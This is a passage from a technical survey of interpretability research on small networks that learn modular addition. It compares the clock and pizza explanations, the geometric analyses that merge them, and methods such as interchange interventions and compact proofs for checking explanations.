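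Among the networks with circular embeddings, most had either low gradient symmetry, which indicates the clock, or low distance irrelevance, which indicates the pizza. Pizzas dominated at low attention rates and clocks at high ones. The attention rate at which clocks took over rose almost linearly with width. The proposed explanation is that a wider network has more powerful linear layers, while each attention weight is still a single number, so attention contributes relatively less. Replacing ReLU with GeLU, a smoother function, or giving the two inputs separate embeddings produced similar results.

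The exact position of the boundary depends on the cutoff used to separate the methods. The researchers say pizzas typically have a distance irrelevance below 0.4, but they used a cutoff of 0.6 to calculate the boundary.

A network with ordinary attention can learn a pizza instead of a clock. Following the trend to a width of 1,024, the team trained networks with an attention rate of 1 and, after several tries, got one with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetry of 0.995, which makes it a pizza by their definition. The method can also change during training. In early checkpoints of a network with full attention, they saw a pattern like the pizza's, which gradually disappeared.

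Some networks near the boundary may use both methods. Each circle works largely on its own, so a network could use the clock method on some circles and the pizza method on others. Zhong and colleagues infer from the gradual change in their measures that such hybrids exist. If they do, a single label for the whole network would be wrong, and anyone using the network as ground truth would have to identify the method used on each circle.

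Later measurements give more reason to be cautious about the labels. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) recomputed both measures for many networks that add modulo 59, using every combination of *a*, *b* and *c* instead of a sample of 100. The scores of networks with constant attention overlapped substantially with those of networks with learned attention. Gradient symmetry separated the two groups better than distance irrelevance did, but neither measure separated them completely.

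The team also tested networks that have no attention and receive the two input vectors side by side instead of added together. These had low gradient symmetry and high distance irrelevance, like a clock, but had no attention weights to do the multiplying. Zhong and colleagues had already seen very high distance irrelevance in networks of this type, with a logit pattern similar but not identical to the clock's, and left them for later study. Because the two measures describe how a network responds to its inputs, networks with different internal steps can score similarly on both.

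### Networks without circular embeddings

Most of the networks in these experiments were neither clocks nor pizzas, because they lacked circular embeddings. Circular embeddings appeared in 34.31% of the one-layer transformers, 9.95% of those with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. Adding the networks without them to the plots made the pattern noisier.

These percentages depend on circularity, a measure of how closely each of the embedding's first four principal components matches a single wave, averaged over the four. Models A and B score about 99.8%, and Zhong and colleagues count a network as circular if it scores at least 99.5%. This threshold is strict enough that a network fails if one component is only 97% a single wave, even when the other three are perfect, so some of the excluded networks may be close to circular. The percentages also depend on the mix of attention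 rates and widths that the team chose to train, and non-circular networks appeared particularly at low attention rates.

Some of the excluded networks look very different, though. In one, the first principal component puts the numbers roughly along a line once they are suitably reordered. In another, the first three components trace a three-dimensional looping curve, which the team compares to a Lissajous curve, the path of a point whose coordinates oscillate at different frequencies. All of these networks answer correctly, but the team did not work out how they add.

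McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the curves in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. In a network that adds modulo 91, they found that the first two principal components both have frequency 35, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. The third has frequency 8, and plotting it against the first gives a Lissajous curve. On this account, the strange curves appear when a plot combines components from two different circles, and the network is built from ordinary waves.

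This explanation accounts for the shape of some plots, but not for why about two-thirds of the one-layer networks fell below the circularity cut-off. Circularity tests each component separately, so a network whose components are all pure waves would pass, whatever their frequencies. McCracken and colleagues' example therefore does not support their claim that the explanation answers all the open questions about non-circular embeddings.

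Researchers also disagree about the circular networks. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, a study of modular multiplication, Nguyen (2026) still cites the clock and pizza algorithms as proof that one task can have several solutions. McCracken and colleagues treat them as two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that networks with constant and with learned attention compute their answers the same way.

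## Are the clock and the pizza two algorithms or one?

McCracken and colleagues propose that the clock and the pizza share a general strategy, the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Its details may vary, much as programmers can write one search procedure with different data structures. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, make the stronger claim that the details also match, and that the clock as Zhong and colleagues described it does not arise in practice.

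### The exact theorem

The Chinese Remainder Theorem applies when a modulus is a product of numbers that share no factors, such as 91, which is 7 times 13. A number's remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13 then determine its remainder modulo 91, so a sum modulo 91 can be computed from two smaller sums, one modulo 7 and one modulo 13.

The sum 50 + 51 modulo 91 can be found from remainders on division by 7 and 13. On division by 7, 50 and 51 leave remainders of 1 and 2, so the answer must leave 3. On division by 13, they leave 11 and 12, which add up to 23, so the answer must leave 10. The numbers below 91 that leave 10 on division by 13 are 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88, and only 10 also leaves 3 on division by 7. Adding directly gives 101, which does leave 10 on division by 91.

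The first list is the multiples of 7 shifted up by 3. The seven possible shifts divide the numbers from 0 to 90 into seven sets of equal size, called cosets. A wave can pick out a coset. For example, a cosine with frequency 13 completes 13 cycles over the 91 numbers, so it repeats every 7 and has the same value at 3, 10, 17 and the rest of the list. A network with neurons tuned to frequencies 13 and 7 could follow the theorem exactly.

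### Approximate cosets

A prime modulus such as 59 has no blocks of this kind, yet networks learn waves for prime moduli too. McCracken and colleagues therefore loosen the definition. For each frequency they find a step size, the number whose product with the frequency leaves remainder 1 when divided by the modulus. (If the frequency and the modulus share a factor, they divide it out first.) An approximate coset is a run of numbers, each one step from the next. Consecutive numbers in the run are next to each other on the circle at that frequency, so the wave has nearly the same value at both.

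Model A, the pizza network that Zhong and colleagues released, has a circle at frequency 44, which is equivalent to 15. Since 15 × 4 is 60, one more than the modulus 59, the step size is 4. Moving 4 from the wave's peak lowers its value only from 1 to 0.994. McCracken and colleagues found that when one of Model A's neurons at this frequency responds strongly to a number, it also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it.

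The definition of an approximate coset is loose. A cosine centred on one number is positive for 29 of the 59 numbers, about half of them, while an exact coset in the example above contains at most a seventh. The definition also puts no useful limit on how long a run can be, and the paper acknowledges that every wave satisfies it. The theorem that neurons activate only on approximate cosets therefore follows almost automatically if the neurons compute waves, so the claim that they compute waves is the one that needs testing.

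The evidence is mixed on whether networks favour exact cosets when these exist. For modulus 66, which is 2 × 3 × 11, McCracken and colleagues found that every architecture they tested preferred frequencies with exact cosets. For modulus 91, they trained networks without attention from 100,000 random starting points and found no preference, with frequencies spread as evenly as for the prime modulus 89. They count both results as strong evidence for their account, but the account is compatible with either outcome, so the results do little to support it.

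### Simple neurons

The proposal about what neurons compute is more specific. Write A, B and C for the angles of *a*, *b* and a candidate answer *c* at one frequency. A "simple neuron" has two fixed angles of its own, S and T, called its phases. Before ReLU, it computes:

cos(A − S) + cos(B − T)

The sum is largest when the inputs are at the angles S and T. The neuron's output weight for the answer *c* is a multiple of cos(C − S − T), so it is largest for the answer at the angle S + T. Products of waves appear only when ReLU transforms the sum nonlinearly.

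To test this model, McCracken and colleagues trained ten networks for each of many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They replaced the neurons' values with the best-fitting formulas and counted a combination as a success only if all ten networks kept 100% accuracy. Most combinations succeeded. In networks without attention, sums of single waves in *a* and *b* were enough in every layer. In transformers, neurons after the first layer also needed waves in *a* + *b*.

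Some neurons don't fit the model. Narrow layers contain more neurons with a second frequency, and about a quarter of runs contained neurons that combine several multiples of one frequency. In one network, removing a whole group of these neurons barely affected accuracy. The model is thus a good approximation of the first layer, where the clock and the pizza should differ.

### How many frequencies a network needs

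The exact theorem splits a modulus *n* into at most about log *n* factors. McCracken and colleagues argue that a network needs a similar number of frequencies, even when those frequencies are unrelated to the factors.

Their argument starts from a simplified network that picks *m* frequencies at random and adds one cosine per frequency. The right answer scores *m*, because every cosine is at its peak. A wrong answer gets close to *m* only if all *m* cosines happen to be near their peaks at once. The probability of this falls exponentially as *m* grows, while the number of wrong answers only grows in proportion to *n*. If every wrong answer should fall short by more than δ*m* with probability at least ρ, the paper's condition is:

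*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For *n* = 59, ρ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, the numerator is 8.16 + 4.61 = 12.76 and the denominator is 3.45 − 1 = 2.45. Their ratio is 5.21, so the network needs six frequencies. With the same ρ and δ, a network with a modulus of one million would need only 14.

Six is a rough figure because the derivation gives all frequencies equal strength, replaces each cosine with a parabola and simplifies a gamma function. With the exact gamma function, the same argument works with only five frequencies. The result also depends on settings such as ρ and δ, and the paper says it isn't clear which values describe real networks. With ρ = 0.5 and δ of about 0.156, the condition becomes *m* > ln *n*.

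The growth rate is easier to test. McCracken and colleagues trained transformers with constant and with learned attention on moduli from 7 to 4,013, and logarithmic curves closely fitted the number of frequencies. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a shorter restatement of their argument, reports nearly identical constants for the two architectures.

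Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding are an exception to the rule. They receive each input as a one-hot vector, which has a separate slot for every number, and they use about half as many frequencies as the modulus, or 29 for modulus 59. Adding a learned embedding or a second layer reduces the number of frequencies to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

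Equal frequency counts are also weak evidence that two networks add in the same way, because both the clock and the pizza need several frequencies. The simplified network in the derivation uses the clock's logits without the pizza's distance factor, so the bound cannot show whether a network has that factor.

### Discs and doughnuts

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked for a difference inside the networks. They grouped neurons by frequency and used each group's pre-activations, the values neurons compute just before ReLU, as coordinates, so that every input pair became a point. With modulus 59, the 3,481 points form a shape.

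The clock and pizza algorithms predict different shapes. If attention has already added the angles, as in the clock algorithm, all input pairs with the same answer land on the same point, and the points form a circle. If the network has only averaged the two input vectors, as in the pizza algorithm, the points fill a disc.

For simple neurons, the shape depends on the phases. If S and T are equal in every neuron, the pre-activation can be rewritten as:

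(cos A + cos B) cos S + (sin A + sin B) sin S

All the neurons in the group then depend on the same two quantities, cos A + cos B and sin A + sin B. These are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, so the shape is a disc. If S and T vary independently, the group depends on cos A, sin A, cos B and sin B separately. The points with these four coordinates form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one angle going round the ring and the other round the tube. Adding the cosines together and the sines together flattens the torus into the disc.

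The team applied principal component analysis to the released checkpoints of Models A and B. In the group shown for each model, the first two components explain more than 99% of the variance and the points form a disc. This is the strongest evidence for merging the two explanations, because Model B was Zhong and colleagues' main example of a clock. If its attention layer had finished adding the angles, its neurons would have received points on a circle, not a disc.

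The claim that the clock does not arise in practice is based on this kind of measurement. The paper also proves that simple neurons with suitably distributed phases can produce only a disc or a torus, but simple neurons contain no products, so the proof excludes the clock by assumption. According to an appendix, some first-layer neurons in networks with learned attention also carry a wave in the summed angle. Attention therefore does some multiplication in these networks, though not enough to replace what ReLU does.

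### Comparing hundreds of networks

To see whether the two checkpoints were typical, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four architectures, all with modulus 59. Two of the architectures were the transformers with constant attention and with learned attention. The other two had no attention, and either added the input vectors or concatenated them.

For each neuron, the team recorded the input pair that activated it most. A simple neuron with equal phases responds most when *a* = *b*, so the distribution of these pairs shows how closely the phases agree. The team compared the distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. In an appendix, they applied the same distance to Zhong and colleagues' two measures, gradient symmetry and distance irrelevance. The table's numbers are best compared within a column.

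| Architectures compared | Pairs that activate neurons most | Gradient symmetry | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Added inputs and constant attention | 0.097 | 1.27 | 0.75 |
| Added inputs and learned attention | 0.124 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Concatenated inputs and learned attention | 0.172 | 1.24 | 1.10 |
| Concatenated inputs and constant attention | 0.199 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
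| Added and concatenated inputs | 0.289 | 1.35 | 1.25 |

By the new measure, the two transformers are much closer to each other than either is to a network with concatenated inputs. The difference between them is small but statistically significant. (A figure caption in the paper gives 0.024 instead of 0.034, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

By contrast, the two transformers are 0.78 apart on gradient symmetry. The paper's table labels this a "very strong difference", but the accompanying text calls the transformers very close under all metrics. The text also says that both are far from vector addition, although the main paper describes their discs as vector addition. These discrepancies may arise partly because the distance measures how distinguishable two groups are, not how much their average scores differ. A network that adds its inputs has a gradient symmetry of exactly 1, so networks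 scoring 0.99 could be easy to tell apart from it without behaving very differently.

For networks with one to three layers, the team also calculated Betti numbers, which count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows. A disc has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). In the first layer, the two transformers and the network with added inputs mostly had discs, while the network with concatenated inputs had a torus. Later layers mostly had discs or circles.

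These counts help rule out a circle in the first layer, but they are weak evidence of how a disc arose, because a filled square and a single point have the same Betti numbers as a disc. The software also misses small holes. Every apparent disc in the logits that the team checked by hand was actually a ring with a hole too small for the software to find.

### From phases to logits

The networks with concatenated inputs show how the old and new measurements fit together. They have separate weights for *a* and *b*, so each neuron can have two unrelated phases. A network that adds its input vectors first has to apply the same weights to both, which makes the phases equal.

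The effect on the logits follows from the simple-neuron formulas. Suppose a group has many neurons without bias terms, with phases spread evenly round the circle. Adding up their outputs, with the output weights given earlier, produces one of two results:

- If S and T are equal, the logit is a multiple of |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C).
- If S and T are independent, the logit is a multiple of cos(A + B − C).

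These are the pizza formula and the clock formula. In the clock formula, the neurons' different responses to *a* − *b* cancel, leaving only the wave in the summed angle. A network can therefore produce the clock's logits without multiplying anything before ReLU. This explains why networks with concatenated inputs score like clocks on Zhong and colleagues' measures despite having no attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that these measures really detect whether the two phases differ.

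The torus also avoids the pizza's weakness with pairs on opposite sides of the circle, because the neurons respond about equally strongly to every pair.

On this view, the pizza and the torus are two ends of one range, with learned attention somewhere in between. But this does not fully explain Model B. If its neurons received an exact disc and had no biases, each frequency's contribution to the logits through those neurons would contain the pizza's distance factor, but Zhong and colleagues found little sign of that factor in Model B.

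The disc explains more than 99% of the variance, but the remainder could still matter for the weakest pairs. With modulus 59, their squared distance from the disc's centre is only about 0.14% of the average, so even half a percent of the variance outside the disc could provide more signal for them than the disc does. This variance might come from differences between the phases or from the products that attention creates. Biases, or a path that bypasses the neurons, could also change the logits. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues do not determine which of these is responsible in Model B.

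The measurements are compatible because they describe different stages of the computation. The pre-activations show that Model B's attention does not finish adding the angles before the neurons receive them, which refutes that part of the original description. The logits and gradients show that networks with learned attention still tend to behave differently from those with constant attention. Nanda and colleagues' account of their own network holds up better, because it already placed most of the multiplication in the ReLU neurons.

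### Why a good fit cannot decide

The clock formula's good fit to Model A's logits was no evidence that the model used the clock algorithm, and a good fit by the pizza formula would not be evidence for the pizza algorithm either. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026) generated artificial logits from each formula and fitted them with the other. Each formula explained 0.81 of the variance in the other's logits.

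The team ran two other tests on its trained networks. In the first, it fitted the clock's waves and then added the pizza's. Adding the pizza's waves raises the explained variance by 0.19 for artificial pizza logits, but never raised it by more than 0.0012 for the trained networks, about the same as for random noise. The second test measured distance irrelevance, which was between 0.976 and 0.990 for the trained networks, also far from a pizza's value.

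These tests rule out the pizza, but they don't show that the networks add the angles before they reach the neurons. The networks had no attention and took two concatenated one-hot vectors as input, so each neuron had separate weights for *a* and *b*. Independent phases should produce a high distance irrelevance in such a network. The result may depend on how the inputs enter the network, so it doesn't show that a transformer wouldn't use the pizza.

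Even when the pizza is ruled out, the clock formula can leave much of the variance in the real logits unexplained. It explained 57% under the team's standard training method, and 42% and 90% under two others. With the standard method, the fitted formula alone still gave the right answer for every unseen pair. The unexplained part correlated only weakly (0.235) between networks with different random starts, so the team found little sign of a second method that the networks shared.

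### What the shared description predicts

The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem could cover networks without circular embeddings, since it only requires neurons that respond in waves. McCracken and colleagues fitted neurons in transformers with up to four layers, and these probably include many non-circular networks, because circular embeddings were rare in the deeper transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained. Some of these networks may look irregular only because of principal component analysis. When two circles in an embedding are almost equally large, the analysis can return directions that mix them, and no direction would then match a single wave even if every neuron did. Confirming this would require circularity scores and neuron fits for the same networks.

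The description covers many networks but omits much of what distinguishes them. It predicts that a network will use waves at several frequencies and that together they will give the right answer the highest score. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes a similar final step in two-layer networks as majority voting. Neither description is enough to predict how strongly a network's logits depend on *a* − *b*. That requires knowing the phases and any products that attention adds.

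The more detailed geometric account has led to one prediction. *Attacking the Representation Manifold*, presented at ICML 2026, divides disturbances to the embeddings into those that shift a wave's phase and those that change its size. It predicted that efficient attacks would target the frequencies a network uses, and experiments confirmed this. The result supports the view that networks depend on these waves, but the same prediction follows from the clock and pizza accounts, so it does not help choose between them.

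The general strategy may be more useful for comparing tasks. *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) describes a multidimensional version for networks that add lists of numbers modulo the same prime. For modular addition, it remains unsettled whether to call the clock and the pizza one algorithm or two. In a review of earlier work, Nguyen still counts them as separate solutions but also notes that the approximate theorem unifies them.

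The labels "clock", "pizza" and "approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem" are too coarse for a network used as ground truth. A more useful record would list the network's frequencies, how closely the two phases agree at each frequency, and how much multiplication the attention layer does. Evaluators could then mark a tool wrong if it reported that Model B's attention adds the angles completely, or that Model B's logits depend on *a* − *b* as strongly as Model A's do.

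## How can an explanation of a small network be checked?

The dispute over the clock and pizza explanations has been hard to settle partly because teams have used different tests, some of which a wrong explanation can easily pass. The six main checks, roughly from weakest to strongest, are fitting a formula, ablation, swapping activity between inputs, repeating the analysis on new networks, reanalysis by another team, and compact proof. The order is only rough because repeating the analysis on new networks tests how widely an explanation applies, while the other checks mostly test whether it is true of a particular network.

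### Fitting, removing and swapping

Fitting a formula to a network's outputs is the weakest check, because different mechanisms can produce similar outputs. A bad fit can count against an explanation, but a good fit doesn't rule out other explanations. For example, it didn't distinguish between the clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition.

Ablation tests whether the network's behaviour depends on the parts an explanation names, but not what those parts compute. For example, removing the key frequencies would ruin a pizza network just as it ruins a clock network. The result also depends on what the researcher replaces the removed activity with, and an average over many inputs can hide rare failures.

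An interchange intervention tests a more specific prediction by copying activity from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) credits the method to work by Geiger and colleagues in 2020 and 2021. InterpBench uses these swaps to train a mechanism into a network, but they can also test an explanation of a finished one. For example, an explanation might be that certain directions in the neurons' activity hold the sum modulo 113. If that is right, copying the activity in those directions from a source run on 10 + 20 into a base run on 3 + 5 should make the network answer 30. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of swaps for which the network gives the output that the explanation predicts.

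*PLOT* (2026) points out that a high score supports the explanation only on the pairs of inputs the researcher tried. An exact match, as defined in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), requires agreement on every pair of base and source inputs. For addition modulo 113, that means about 163 million pairs for each place in the network.

The swap in the example also can't distinguish a clock from a pizza. A pizza network would answer 30 too, because the swap carries over everything the neurons have computed about the sum. Swapping activity between 3 + 5 and 1 + 7 would be a better test. The sums are equal, so a perfect clock's logits would stay the same, but a pizza's would change in size because the numbers being added are 2 apart in the first sum and 6 apart in the second. Interchange accuracy would not show this change if it recorded only the final answer.

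Passing these tests is therefore limited evidence that an explanation is correct. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues got similar intervention results from a network that the explanation being tested could not describe. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) counted many explanations that fit the same tiny network.

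### New networks and new analyses

Training more networks from different random starts shows whether an explanation describes a typical result of training or an accident, but it doesn't correct a faulty test. If a test can't distinguish the Clock algorithm for modular addition from the Pizza algorithm in one network, running it on hundreds of networks won't fix that.

Another team may use different measurements and assumptions, so its analysis can expose errors that the first team would have repeated. People use "confirmation" both when a second analysis supports a claim and when it supports one part of an explanation but replaces another. *Grokking Can Be Steered* confirmed Nanda and colleagues' claim that networks depend on a few frequencies. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' reanalysis of Model B confirmed that the network uses waves, but replaced the claim that its attention layer finishes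 adding the angles.

Saying that later work "confirmed the clock" would hide this difference. Anyone using a network as ground truth needs to know which individual claims have held up when tested. A newer account needs as much testing as the one it replaces.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

None of these checks determines how good an explanation has to be. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test with a numerical result. It uses an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy, then measures how close the bound is to the true accuracy and how much computation it takes to check the proof.

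Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy without any explanation, but takes the most computation. Running a perfectly accurate network on half the inputs guarantees an accuracy of at least 50%. In an interview with Filan (2025), *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross describes this linear trade-off between computation and guaranteed accuracy as the baseline for a proof that uses no understanding of the network. A useful explanation should give a higher guarantee for the same amount of computation. Only the time needed to check the proof counts, so researchers can study the network for months without making the proof any longer.

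The team trained 151 transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks have one attention head and no MLP, and they get 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs right on average. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by 1, and copies the numbers it attends to into the logits. For the inputs 5, 10, 20 and 21, it puts about 77% of its weight on 21 and nearly all the rest on 20, so the network outputs 21. The order of the numbers hardly matters, since setting the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero changed average accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93%.

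A proof can use the fact that an attention head computes a weighted average. For example, if the network correctly answers 40 for all the relevant sequences made up of only 40, 30 and 10, and for those made up of only 40, 30 and 20, it must also answer correctly for the sequence 10, 20, 40, 30. The proof therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the computation it requires grows with the cube of how many different numbers the network can take as input. Proofs that require less computation use more of the explanation, including the finding that the attention a number receives depends mainly on its size.

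| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, with attention scores simplified to their main pattern | 67.5% | 4 million |

The operation counts are rounded to powers of two. The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and its bound is less than five percentage points looser. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this tradeoff between a tight bound and a short proof as a tradeoff between an explanation's accuracy and its simplicity.

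The advantage grows with the length of the input. For a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers, trying every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which the team estimates is 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

### The steps of a compact proof

Wu and colleagues describe a four-step way to check explanations that are detailed enough to specify a whole network. The earlier example of addition modulo 7 shows how it works.

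1. **Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.** An ideal clock with all three frequencies gives the right answer a logit of 3 and every wrong answer −0.5.
2. **Find a lower bound on its margin.** The margin is the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one, here 3.5. The ideal logits depend only on *a* + *b* − *c*, so one calculation covers all 49 input pairs.
3. **Bound the distance between the idealised network and the real one.** Suppose the differences between their weights could lower the right answer's logit by at most 0.8 and raise a wrong one by at most 0.9. The distance is then at most 1.7.
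4. **Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the distance.** With a margin of 3.5 and a distance of at most 1.7, the right answer still wins by at least 1.8.

If the distance is at most 1.7 for 45 pairs but could be as much as 4 for the other four, the guaranteed accuracy is 45/49, or 91.8%. The real network may answer those four pairs correctly too, but the proof does not establish this.

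The proof is compact only if steps 2 and 3 are fast. Measuring the distance by running the real network on every pair would be no better than recording its answers. Provers instead look for symmetries in the idealised network and for fast ways to bound the effect of the remaining weights.

### Why good and bad bounds are unequal evidence

The program that calculates the lower bound on accuracy must never return a bound above the true accuracy, even when it is given a false explanation. A false explanation usually produces an idealised network far from the real one, so the distance between them is much larger than the margin and the bound drops towards zero. A tight bound is therefore strong evidence for the explanation, provided it is also fast to compute. Running the network on every input gives a perfectly tight bound without any explanation, so the time saved over doing that shows that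 the explanation helped to establish the bound.

A good bound supports only the claims that its proof uses. The cubic proof guarantees 95.3% accuracy without using the fact that attention grows with the size of the number, so it isn't evidence for that part of the explanation. Another explanation might also give an equally good bound.

A useless bound is much weaker evidence, because a proof must assume the worst case for anything it leaves unexplained. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with the most harmful values possible. Small errors in a real network may mostly cancel out, but a proof must allow for them all adding up unless that can be ruled out with little computation. When they simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error,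 which made the guarantee worthless.

The guarantee also depends on the prover's skill. The team simplified one minor part of the network, the direct path around the attention head, and bounded the resulting error in two ways. One gave an average guarantee of 63.3% and the other 0.0003%, and both took about the same amount of computation. The network and the simplification were the same, so the low figure is weak evidence about whether the explanation is true.

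Bounds give some indication of how closely an explanation matches a network. Among proofs that reduced the attention scores to one main pattern, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks where that pattern was more dominant. But even for the type of proof with the clearest trend, the pattern's dominance accounted for only 41% of the variance in the bounds.

### Opening the pizza's ReLU layer

Gross told Filan that the nonlinear parts of a network seem to be the hardest to compress. The networks that pick the largest number avoid much of this difficulty because they have no MLP. Yip and colleagues addressed this difficulty in pizza networks that add modulo 59. Zhong and colleagues had found that the ReLU layer in these networks doubles the angle of the midpoint, but had not explained how all its neurons do this together.

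Yip and colleagues sorted the 512 neurons of their main network by frequency. As before, let A, B and C be the angles of *a*, *b* and a candidate answer *c* at one frequency. Apart from the pizza's distance factor, a neuron with phase φ outputs a multiple of ReLU(cos((A + B)/2 + φ)), and its output weight for *c* is a multiple of cos(C + 2φ). The factor of two comes from measurements in which the phases of the output weights were almost exactly twice those of the inputs, with an *R*² above 0.99 at the frequency shown in the paper.

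The phases are spread around the whole circle, so adding up the neurons' contributions approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos((A + B)/2 + φ)) cos(C + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(A + B − C), with φ running from −π to π

To see why, let *u* = φ + (A + B)/2. The second cosine becomes cos(2*u* − (A + B − C)), and the limits don't need to change because the integral still covers a full circle. Expanding this cosine gives one term with cos 2*u* and one with sin 2*u*. The sine term integrates to zero by symmetry. The integral of ReLU(cos *u*) cos 2*u* is ⅔, so the cosine term gives ⅔ cos(A + B − C). Restoring the distance factor gives the pizza formula.

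A network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral with a sum of rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, whose width depends on the size of the neuron's weights and whose height is the value of the curve at the neuron's phase. For 3 + 5 modulo 7 at frequency 1, the exact integral gives a score of 0.667 for the right answer and 0.416 for each of the two closest wrong answers. Eight neurons with phases 45° apart give 0.605 for the right answer and 0.388 and 0.367 for those two wrong answers. With 16 neurons, the right answer's score is 0.674, within about 1% of the exact value.

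The team could then put an upper limit on the error without running the network on all 3,481 input pairs. The slope of the curve is never more than 2, so the curve stays close to the top of each rectangle if the rectangle is narrow. They added up the largest possible errors, plus an allowance for output phases that aren't exactly doubled, to get one limit that applies to every *a*, *b* and *c*. The calculation takes time linear in the number of parameters in the layer. The table shows the errors relative to the average size of the integral, so a limit of 1 or more would be useless.

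| Frequency | Actual error | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The limits are 11 to 16 times larger than the actual errors. The errors in neighbouring rectangles can have opposite signs and partly cancel, but the team doesn't know how to account for this efficiently.

The figures also cover only half of ReLU. Yip and colleagues split ReLU(*x*) into |*x*|/2 and *x*/2 and applied the bound only to |*x*|/2. They argue that *x*/2 is easy to describe separately because it is linear and integrates to zero. An appendix gives considerably weaker bounds for the whole function. These are 0.81 to 0.95 times the size of the integral for three of the frequencies and about 1.3 times for frequency 12, which makes that bound useless.

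In the real network, the linear half still affects the logits. The clock formula fits the full logits better than the pizza formula (*R*² of 0.98 against 0.86), even though the network has constant attention. With only the absolute-value half, the pizza formula reaches 0.99 and the clock formula 0.85. The linear half contributes the same correction as the accompanying pizzas that Zhong and colleagues found. Choosing the formula with the better fit to the full logits would therefore have mislabeled this network. Zhong and colleagues may have avoided this in Model A because they fitted one circle at a time, which removes the accompanying circles.

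To see how general the explanation is, the team trained 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its inputs and outputs, leaving aside neurons dominated by a constant. These 100 networks had 358 network-frequency pairs in total, and in 82% of the pairs, the actual integration errors were all below 0.1. The explanation therefore applies to many of the networks, but not all.

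This work gives a partial compact proof. It bounds the integration error in one layer but doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the whole network. A full proof, left for future work, would also have to cover the linear half of ReLU, the biases and the paths that bypass the layer.

### Beyond proofs written by hand

Each of these proofs required people to work out a strategy for a particular kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate a proof from a crosscoder, a tool trained to reconstruct the activity in many layers from one shared set of features. The proof treats the features as if they passed through each layer separately, then bounds the error from their interactions. On a small language model that writes children's stories, the errors are still too large for a useful guarantee about the whole model, but the bounds for a single MLP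 layer are not vacuous.

Training the crosscoder with a penalty on interactions made its features easier to separate. The largest feature's average share of a neuron's input rose from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. This could make future bounds tighter, but the penalty changes only the crosscoder and leaves the model's computation the same.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses automatic verification programs to find circuits with guarantees that hold over continuous ranges of inputs. How well the method scales depends on these programs, which are still limited on state-of-the-art models.

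Another approach gives up the worst-case guarantee, so harmless noise no longer ruins the result. *AlgZoo*, a collection that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, contains models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC judges an explanation by whether it helps estimate a model's accuracy from its structure at least as efficiently as testing random inputs. For a 10-parameter model that finds the position of the smaller of two numbers, ARC used a few operations to estimate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. Random testing would have needed tens of thousands of samples.

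The method quickly becomes difficult as models grow. ARC considers a 32-parameter model more or less understood, but not a 432-parameter model that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Its researchers worked out what five of that model's 16 hidden neurons roughly compute and used the idea to build a different network by hand that reaches 99%. However, they could not use this partial understanding to estimate the original model's accuracy as well as random testing does. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that beats random testing on wide networks with random weights, but the method has good guarantees only before training begins.

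## What do networks trained to multiply group elements compute?

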